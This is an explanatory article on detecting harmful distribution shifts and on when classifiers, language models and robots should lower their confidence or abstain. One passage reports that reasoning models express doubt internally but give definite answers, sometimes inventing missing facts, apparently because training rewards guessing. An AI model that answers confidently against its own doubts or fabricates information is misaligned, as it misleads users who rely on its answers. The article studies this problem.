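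For example, suppose a classifier with three categories gives an input the correct label A, and after weighting, the input counts 1 in the old data and 1.5 in the new batch. The best critic should disagree, since disagreeing gains 1.5 and loses 1. But Detectron's substitute splits the 1.5 equally between labels B and C, so the critic's optimal probabilities are 1/2.5 = 40% for A and 0.75/2.5 = 30% for each of the others, and it still answers A. With K categories, the critic changes its answer only when the new weight is more than K − 1 times the old one.

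A critic that disagrees with the model too rarely makes a harmful shift look harmless. Marchant and colleagues' corrected loss produced a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the cases they tested and made the test for harmful shifts more powerful.

Training new critics for each batch is also slow. D3M, a Bayesian method from 2025, instead draws many classifiers from an approximate posterior and measures how strongly they can disagree with the deployed one. It then compares this disagreement with values from familiar batches, but it misses any classification rule that the posterior doesn't cover.

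### A disagreement test for tables

Nguyen and colleagues designed CALD for prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which predict missing labels in tables. Developers pretrain a PFN on millions of artificial tables. A user then gives it a labelled table along with new rows, and it predicts the new labels without further training. Training a second copy to act as critic would be far too expensive, so CALD briefly adjusts the last part of the network:

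1. It sets aside some labelled familiar rows, called the anchor.
2. It takes a batch of new rows and records the network's answers.
3. For 50 steps, it trains the last part of the network to answer the anchor correctly and to contradict its own answers on the batch.
4. It measures the final loss on the anchor and compares it with the losses from 50 familiar batches. If the loss is among the lowest 5%, it raises an alarm.

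A low loss is a warning sign because it suggests that the batch is unlike the anchor. When the two are similar, contradicting answers on the batch also makes answers on the anchor worse, so the anchor loss stays high. The network can change its answers on the batch with less harm to those on the anchor when the two differ.

When a batch comes from the familiar source, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee doesn't cover a benign shift, because the batch then comes from a different source. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a severe enough shift lowers the average anchor loss, but the theorem's condition failed on all ten benchmarks they checked. The conflict was still weaker for shifted batches on nine of the ten, so the explanation seems sound even though the theorem doesn't apply.

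They tested CALD with two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 datasets, some of which were pictures or texts that another network had converted into tables. Seven shifts were benign, meaning that accuracy fell by no more than 4.8 points, and seven were harmful. The next table shows the average results for each group, with the false alarm rate fixed at 5% on familiar data.

| Monitor | Silent on benign shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
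|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 57% | 95% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 47% | 77% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 45% | 95% |
| GradOrth (uses gradients) | 64% | 76% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 17% | 94% |

CALD with TabICL had a better balance than the others, but its advantage over the maximum softmax probability was modest. The comparison favoured CALD because Nguyen and colleagues chose its learning rate for each dataset using known shifted data. The false alarm guarantee doesn't cover that choice, though they report similar average detection with a fixed learning rate.

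CALD's clearest success was on a shift from men's to women's records in an American census. The network predicted who had a high income, and its accuracy rose by 9.4 points because fewer women than men had one. CALD never raised an alarm, while 12 of the 15 other monitors always did.

CALD did badly when a hospital dataset changed from emergency to elective admissions. It nearly always raised an alarm, although accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues examined this and three other benign shifts more closely. On all four, nearest-neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance and maximum mean discrepancy separated old data from new with an AUROC above 0.92. The maximum softmax probability was less consistent, with AUROCs from 0.764 to 1.000. The inputs had therefore changed a lot, but mostly among cases that didn't affect the number of errors.

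The results also depend on how large a drop in accuracy counts as harmful. Three of the seven benign shifts reduced accuracy by 3.1 to 4.5 points. With a tolerance of 3 points, these three would be harmful, and CALD's frequent alarms on one of them, a set of bank marketing calls, would be correct.

### Adding a check on confidence

Nguyen and colleagues then added the condition that the network's average confidence must also have fallen. In the clinic, if a classifier had the right confidence for each group, its average confidence would fall from 96.2% to 89%. This 7.2-point drop is the same as the rise in the error rate. If both groups had the same error rate, average confidence wouldn't change.

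With TabPFN and a fixed learning rate, CALD alone correctly raised no alarm on benign shifts 50% of the time. Adding the second condition increased this to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. The second condition removed every false alarm for the elective admissions but didn't help with the bank calls, where confidence fell sharply although accuracy fell by only 4.4 points.

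The confidence check alone did better than this comparison suggests, staying silent on 76% of benign shifts and catching 97% of harmful ones. Requiring both alarms increased silence on benign shifts by 7 percentage points but reduced detection of harmful ones by 20, a poor tradeoff if a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. CALD adds its guarantee for familiar batches, which the combined monitor keeps because it raises an alarm only when CALD does.

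Using confidence to detect harmful shifts assumes that the network is less confident when it is more often wrong, which is much of what a monitor is supposed to check. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an overconfident model would suppress true alarms. Networks often stay confident about inputs unlike their training data, and under a pure concept shift their confidence can't change.

### Testing only what a class of rules can use

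Learning theory offers guarantees for shifts of any size if the correct rule belongs to a known class. Suppose the correct rule is "malignant if the lesion is wider than c", with c unknown. The widest benign lesion in the training data measures 5.9 millimetres and the narrowest malignant one 6.1, so c lies between them. If a new clinic sees only lesions of 8 to 10 millimetres, the inputs have changed greatly, but every rule that fits the training data classifies them as malignant. Those rules give different answers for lesions of 5.95 to 6.05 millimetres, even though these sizes are within the training range. A change in the colour of the photographs is irrelevant because no rule in the class uses colour.

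Goldwasser and colleagues built an algorithm on this principle in 2020. It receives labelled training examples and unlabelled new ones, which an adversary may have chosen. It first fits a classifier to the training data, then searches the same class for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees on many of the new ones it has not yet rejected. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier.

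This works because the correct rule also agrees with the classifier on the training examples. If the classifier were still wrong about many accepted inputs, the correct rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the search would have found that rule or a similar one. The algorithm also rejects few familiar inputs, since every rule it uses agrees with the classifier on the training data.

With n training examples and n new ones, the error rate on new inputs and the rejection rate on familiar ones are both at most about √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the VC dimension of the class of rules. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, this gives about 1%. Nothing limits how many new inputs the algorithm rejects, even if the classifier is right about all of them.

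The search can be too slow for many classes of rules. Older bounds have a similar problem because they need the largest disagreement between any two rules in the class, which Marchant and colleagues call intractable to compute. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan addressed this in 2024 using a framework called testable learning with distribution shift. Their algorithm either accepts the new data and provides a classifier with low error on it, or rejects the data. It must accept, with high probability, when the distribution of inputs hasn't changed.

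One of their tests compares the moments of the two sets of inputs, such as the average of each input variable, of its square, and of the product of each pair of variables. For suitable classes of classifiers, matching enough of these averages guarantees that the error stays low, so the test doesn't need to check for other differences. The efficient algorithms cover simple classes, such as decision trees and rules with a flat boundary, and assume that the training inputs follow a normal or other simple distribution. Nobody has comparable guarantees for a large image classifier.

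These tests may also refuse a harmless shift, since they are only required to accept when nothing has changed. If no rule in the class fits both the old and new data well, the error bound they guarantee rises accordingly. Checking whether such a rule exists would require new labels. In the lesion example, a clinic with harmless moles 9 millimetres wide would get wrong answers that the test had approved.

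### Matching harmful shifts with harmless ones

The proof already settles the question for pure concept shift. For changes in the inputs, researchers need pairs of shifts that are equally easy to detect but differ in how much harm they do. They could mix groups with known error rates, as in the clinic, so that one mix raises the model's error and another doesn't, then adjust both mixes until a two-sample test distinguishes each from the old data equally well. A monitor that only measures the size of a shift would then raise alarms equally often for both.

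The researchers would fix every setting beforehand and keep the new labels hidden until they had recorded the monitors' outputs. They would test changes in the mix of familiar inputs separately from inputs outside the old range, such as pictures from a new camera, and repeat the analysis with several tolerances. The baselines should include average confidence alone and a monitor that receives 200 random labels. The comparison would add up the losses from missed errors, needless alarms and labelling work.

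If a label-free monitor had the lowest total loss on kinds of shift its designers had never tried, clinics could rely on it to detect changes in the inputs and label occasional cases to detect changes in the definitions. If it did well on new mixes but failed on the new camera, clinics would need to label random cases whenever patients or equipment fell outside the old data. If average confidence did as well as the more elaborate monitors, better calibration would probably be more useful than another test.

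## What counts as a relevant shift for language models and robots

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers that choose from a fixed list of categories. A language model answers in words and a robot responds by moving, so it is less clear what a new category would be for either. A departure from the training data is also harder to define. A language model learns from an enormous collection of text, and if its developer doesn't disclose that text, a company using the model can't measure how far a question lies from it.

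A language model with a narrow job still has a fixed list of requests to handle. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes dialogue systems of this kind, which should notice when a user wants something outside the list. Open-ended questions need a different test because they have no such list.

### What can replace a new category

One way to decide whether a shift is relevant is to ask whether any direct answer would be acceptable. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give her dog. If she adds that the dog weighs 10 kg, the answer is 50 mg, even if she writes in capitals, rephrases the question or mentions the dog's name. Deleting the weight changes only a few characters, but then no single dose is right.

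They distinguish six situations in which a model should abstain. Abstaining includes asking for details or pointing out a mistake in the question. The other examples in the table are invented.

| Situation | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | "The vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. How much should I give her?" | The dog's weight |
| Unclear intent | "How should I treat my dog?" | Asking whether the owner means medicine or a snack |
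| False premise | "Which antibiotic kills the dog flu virus?" | Explaining that antibiotics don't kill viruses |
| Out-of-date knowledge | "Has the maker recalled this medicine?" | A current source |
| Unknown answer | "What was the first tame dog called?" | Nothing available today |
| Matter of opinion | "Are beagles nicer than poodles?" | Nothing, since it depends on the owner |

Any of these questions can look ordinary. The one about the dose may resemble thousands in the training text, so a detector for unfamiliar text would probably not flag it. An unfamiliar subject, meanwhile, doesn't always call for low confidence. A model that has never encountered a certain village should have low confidence about its population, unless the prompt includes the census figure.

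Out-of-date knowledge is a form of concept shift, because the question can stay the same while the right answer changes. Lang and colleagues point out that every language model's knowledge stops at a cut-off date. How far confidence should fall after that date depends on how quickly the facts change. Confidence about the capital of France should hardly fall, but confidence about who runs a company should fall faster. Suppose a model was 99% sure who ran a company when its training data ended, and 5% of companies replace their chief executive each year. Two years later, its confidence should be 0.99 × 0.95², or about 89%. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having to look the answer up, the model should look it up whenever its confidence is below 90%, as it is here.

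For a robot, the equivalent of a wrong answer is an action that fails, such as dropping the medicine bottle.

### Changes of format and wording

Ideally, formatting would have no effect on a language model's confidence, because it doesn't change the right answer. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how formatting affects accuracy. They wrote rules for generating prompts that differ only in capital letters, spacing, separators and numbering style, then tried 10 formats on each of 53 tasks. The accuracy gap between the best and worst formats had a median of 7.5 percentage points and reached 76 points for one model, LLaMA-2-13B. The gap remained with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions.

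A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so developers can't make a single list of bad formats for all models. The ranking of models could also change with the format. When one version of LLaMA-2 (13 or 70 billion parameters) led the other by at least 2 points in one format, it trailed by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time.

The scoring method may explain part of the gap. Sclar and colleagues mainly checked which of the permitted answers the model assigned the highest probability. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that this method, like matching exact words, can miss correct answers, for example when a model would answer "doctor" but the listed answer is "physician". The paper tested 7 models on 6 benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, the results varied much less between templates.

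Synonyms are a less likely explanation when the answer is a single letter. *Safety-Flag* (2026) had language models decide whether to flag a text under a content policy, and swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On one benchmark, this raised OLMo-2-7B's false alarm rate from 3% to 73% and cut its miss rate from 80% to 2%. The effect depended on the model. On another benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's false alarm rate fell only from 12% to 6%, and its miss rate rose from 27% to 33%.

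Results on paraphrases are also mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first, and found no statistically reliable change in the choices of four models. But a review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions still do worse on valid phrasings absent from their training.

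These experiments measure models' answers but not their confidence. An ideal model would be equally confident in every format, but a model that is right 90% of the time in one format and 60% in another should be less confident in the second. Some evidence suggests that confidence already falls when format affects the answer. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes an earlier finding that models were more confident in answers that were stable across equivalent prompts.

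Asking a model the same question in two ways can also reveal errors without labeled data. If a question has one right answer and the model gives two different answers, at least one is wrong. A model that does this on 20% of questions can't have an average accuracy above 90% across the two prompts. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the model can make the same mistake twice.

### Irrelevant text and a forgotten fact

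Irrelevant text can make a model answer wrongly even when the prompt contains the answer. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models eight randomly paired nouns and action words. A prompt might pair "baker" with "sweep". After the pairs came 64 random tokens (words or parts of words), then a question asking for the action paired with one of the nouns. Accuracy ranged from 11% to 98%.

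They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the right action from the model's internal features. On questions that a model got wrong, the probe was right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight actions. So the features sometimes contained the right answer even when the model got it wrong. When the researchers changed only the noun they asked about, the probe's answer tended to change to match, so the probe wasn't just picking the most recent action.

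The probe's answer can therefore serve as a second opinion. If p is the probe's confidence in its own answer, the detector score is

+p if the probe and the model agree, and −p if they disagree

Suppose the probe assigns 80% probability to "sweep". The score is +0.8 if the model also answers "sweep" and −0.8 if it answers "paint". This score distinguished right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, raising AUROC by 0.079. Without the sign, the probe's confidence raised AUROC by only 0.003, because the probe can assign high probability to the right answer when the model gives a wrong one.

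The advantage mostly persisted when the prompts changed. It averaged 0.120 across six models under the original conditions. Ravulapalli and colleagues then tried new nouns and actions, new distracting prose, and a different amount of distracting text, without retraining the probe. The advantage was positive for every model under each change and averaged 0.100. When they combined two changes, it stayed positive for five models but became negative for OLMoE-1B-7B, which had the smallest advantage under the original conditions.

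The case for using a probe is weaker than these comparisons suggest. On the original task, the entropy of the model's answer probabilities did almost as well, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The tests under changed conditions compared the probe only with the model's confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest logits, so entropy might have worked well there too. The probe also requires access to the model's internal features, and the test used artificial prompts with one-word answers. When a later instruction in the prompt replaced an earlier pairing, the probe was little better than chance on the model's errors.

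### Questions that should make a model hesitate

Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often 20 models decline to answer when they should, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They made some questions by removing the information before the final question in a math problem. For instance, "Ann has 12 apples and buys 5. How many does she have?" would become "How many does she have?" Another language model judged whether each response declined to answer, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people checked.

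The models declined nearly every question in one collection with unknown answers, but almost none in a collection of medical questions. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Better accuracy didn't always help, since the more accurate models tended to abstain less often on questions whose answers had changed since training. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

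Training a model to reason through problems step by step made it abstain less. Two models trained this way abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, including in mathematics and science. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Both often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite final answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models had internal information about whether a problem was solvable but didn't abstain accordingly.

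Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is responsible. Suppose training gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so training favours the guess. If training penalised an error ten times as much as a referral, referring the question would score better. Instructions describing when to abstain made the models abstain more often, without many more needless refusals. This suggests that some failures came from the models' habits rather than from being unable to recognise the problem, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that instructions alone can fix the underlying weakness.

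### Robots that measure their own failures

A robot can often observe whether it has succeeded, so it may not need someone to supply the right answer. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses the robot's success or failure to define a relevant shift. Each attempt has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 0 for lifting a mug and 1 for failing to lift it. A new set of environments counts as out-of-distribution only if the robot's expected cost is higher there than in training.

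The alarm works like the test that compares a classifier's old and new error rates. Training gives an upper bound U on the expected cost in familiar environments, and n attempts in the new environments give a lower bound on the cost there. The detector raises an alarm if

average new cost − √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n) > U

The chance of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′, the sum of the chances that each bound is wrong. A similar test in the other direction can show that the cost has not risen. If neither test succeeds, the result is "unknown".

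Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm to grasp mugs and then gave it bowls. In this experiment, U was 0.1 and δ was 1%. If δ′ is 4%, the total false alarm rate is at most 5%, and the alarm requires 3 failures in 3 attempts, 6 in 10, or 23 in 100. The method therefore detects a disastrous change quickly and a small one slowly. With the bowls, the alarm went off after 4 attempts in simulation and 3 with a real arm. The guarantee is for a number of attempts fixed in advance, so checking after every grasp would make a false alarm more likely.

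They also trained a drone to avoid obstacles and tested it on a new arrangement that was no harder than the training environments. The maximum softmax probability flagged 100% of the test batches and the maximum logit 98.6%, while the cost-based detector flagged 0.1%. With a real drone, the cost-based detector detected a strong wind from a fan. The drone's controller used only depth images, which don't show wind, so a detector based on the controller's outputs would have missed it. But after 10 flights with narrower gaps between obstacles, the evidence was still too weak to trigger an alarm.

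The main drawback is that the detector can respond only after the robot fails. That is acceptable when a robot might drop a mug, but not when a drone might hit someone. The result also depends on the cost function. If lifting a mug counts as success, a robot that lifts the mug but spills the coffee every time will never trigger an alarm.

### Estimating success before the task is over

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, try to warn of a failure while the robot is still working. Their method is for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some of these models don't produce a probability for each action, so the method uses their internal features:

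1. It assigns a random list of +1s and −1s to each moment in a set of successful demonstrations, and trains a small network to predict the list from the model's features at that moment.
2. It squares the network's outputs and adds them up. If a situation occurred only once, the network can learn its list exactly, so each squared output is 1. If it occurred 100 times, the best prediction is the average of 100 random lists, and each squared output averages only 0.01. A high total therefore means that the situation is rare in successful demonstrations.
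3. It takes account of how far the task has progressed, since an open gripper is normal before a grasp but not after one.
4. It combines the scores so far into a number u, by taking their average or maximum, and uses labelled successes and failures to fit α and β in

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(αu − β))

The tests covered two robot models under many kinds of change. The table gives the models' success rates for some of these changes. The object changes come from a different benchmark than the other three.

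| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 91% |
| Objects | 65% | 86% |
| Layout | 50% | 80% |
| Camera | 3% | 16% |
| Lighting | 35% | 96% |

New lighting was disastrous for OpenVLA-OFT and harmless for π0.5, so whether it should lower confidence depends on the model.

Huang and colleagues evaluated the confidence estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better. For OpenVLA-OFT on the benchmark with the camera and lighting changes, VLAConf and an earlier method both scored 0.173 before the robot moved. Partway through the task, VLAConf scored 0.033 and the earlier method scored 0.175.

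This improvement is probably overstated. VLAConf used labelled attempts from each altered benchmark to fit its probabilities, which a developer couldn't do for an unexpected change. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure of progress is retrospective. For successful attempts, "halfway" means half the time the robot took to succeed, which nobody knows until it finishes. If failed attempts run until a time limit, their halfway point comes later, so the maximum score has more time to rise.

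VLAConf was badly overconfident in some attempts that failed. Under changes that the benchmark calls semantic, π0.5 succeeded 96.6% of the time, and VLAConf had a low Brier score of 0.034. Giving every attempt 100% would have scored the same, because 3.4% of attempts failed. VLAConf's average cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes much more, was 0.94, whereas giving every attempt 96.6% would have scored 0.15. VLAConf must therefore have been almost certain of success in some of the failed attempts. Huang and colleagues report the same problem with changes of lighting.

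VLAConf's results on a real robot arm were also modest. The arm put a cup on a table in 48 of 50 attempts, put a toy duck in a cooker in 43 of 53, and folded a towel in 24 of 48. VLAConf's Brier scores on these tasks were 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271. Giving every attempt the average success rate for its task would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250, although nobody would know those rates exactly in advance.

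The estimates can still be useful for deciding when to ask for help. In simulation, π0.5 succeeded in 88.7% of 300 attempts without help. When an expert system took over briefly in the 10% of attempts that VLAConf rated as riskiest, success rose to 94.7%. When it helped in a similar number of randomly chosen attempts, success rose only to 89.7%. This test was also retrospective, because it ranked attempts after they had finished.

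### Restating the four views

The view that a shift matters only if the model makes errors under it extends best to language models and robots, because it doesn't require a list of categories or access to the training data. The equivalent of a wrong label is an unacceptable response for a language model and a higher cost for a robot. This view covers shifts such as swapped letters, wind and new lighting, which matter to some models and not to others. Deciding what is acceptable is difficult, since a language model that judges answers makes mistakes and a cost function can omit harms such as spilled coffee.

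It also still handles lucky guesses poorly. If a language model assumes that the dog weighs 10 kg and happens to be right, the dose is correct but the confidence was unjustified. The view that confidence should fall where the answer is undecided handles this case better, provided "undecided" means undecided by the training data and the prompt together. If the dog is equally likely to weigh 5, 10 or 20 kg, then doses of 25, 50 and 100 mg should each get a third of the probability, and asking the owner the dog's weight would determine which is right. But this view can't explain the errors with nouns and actions, because the prompt fully determined the answer.

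If only a change of meaning should lower confidence, the language model's equivalent of an input from a new category is a question with no correct direct answer. This describes well what an ideal language model should notice. A false premise should lower its confidence in any direct answer, but it can be very confident that the premise is false. The view is too lenient as a rule for existing models, because swapping two letters caused many errors without changing the meaning.

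The view that any departure from the training data counts as a relevant shift needs the most revision, because users often can't examine those data and an unanswerable question can look ordinary. The view works better for robots if departure is measured from past successes instead, as VLAConf's raw score does. Converting that score into a probability still requires labelled failures, because a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar room and fail in a familiar one.
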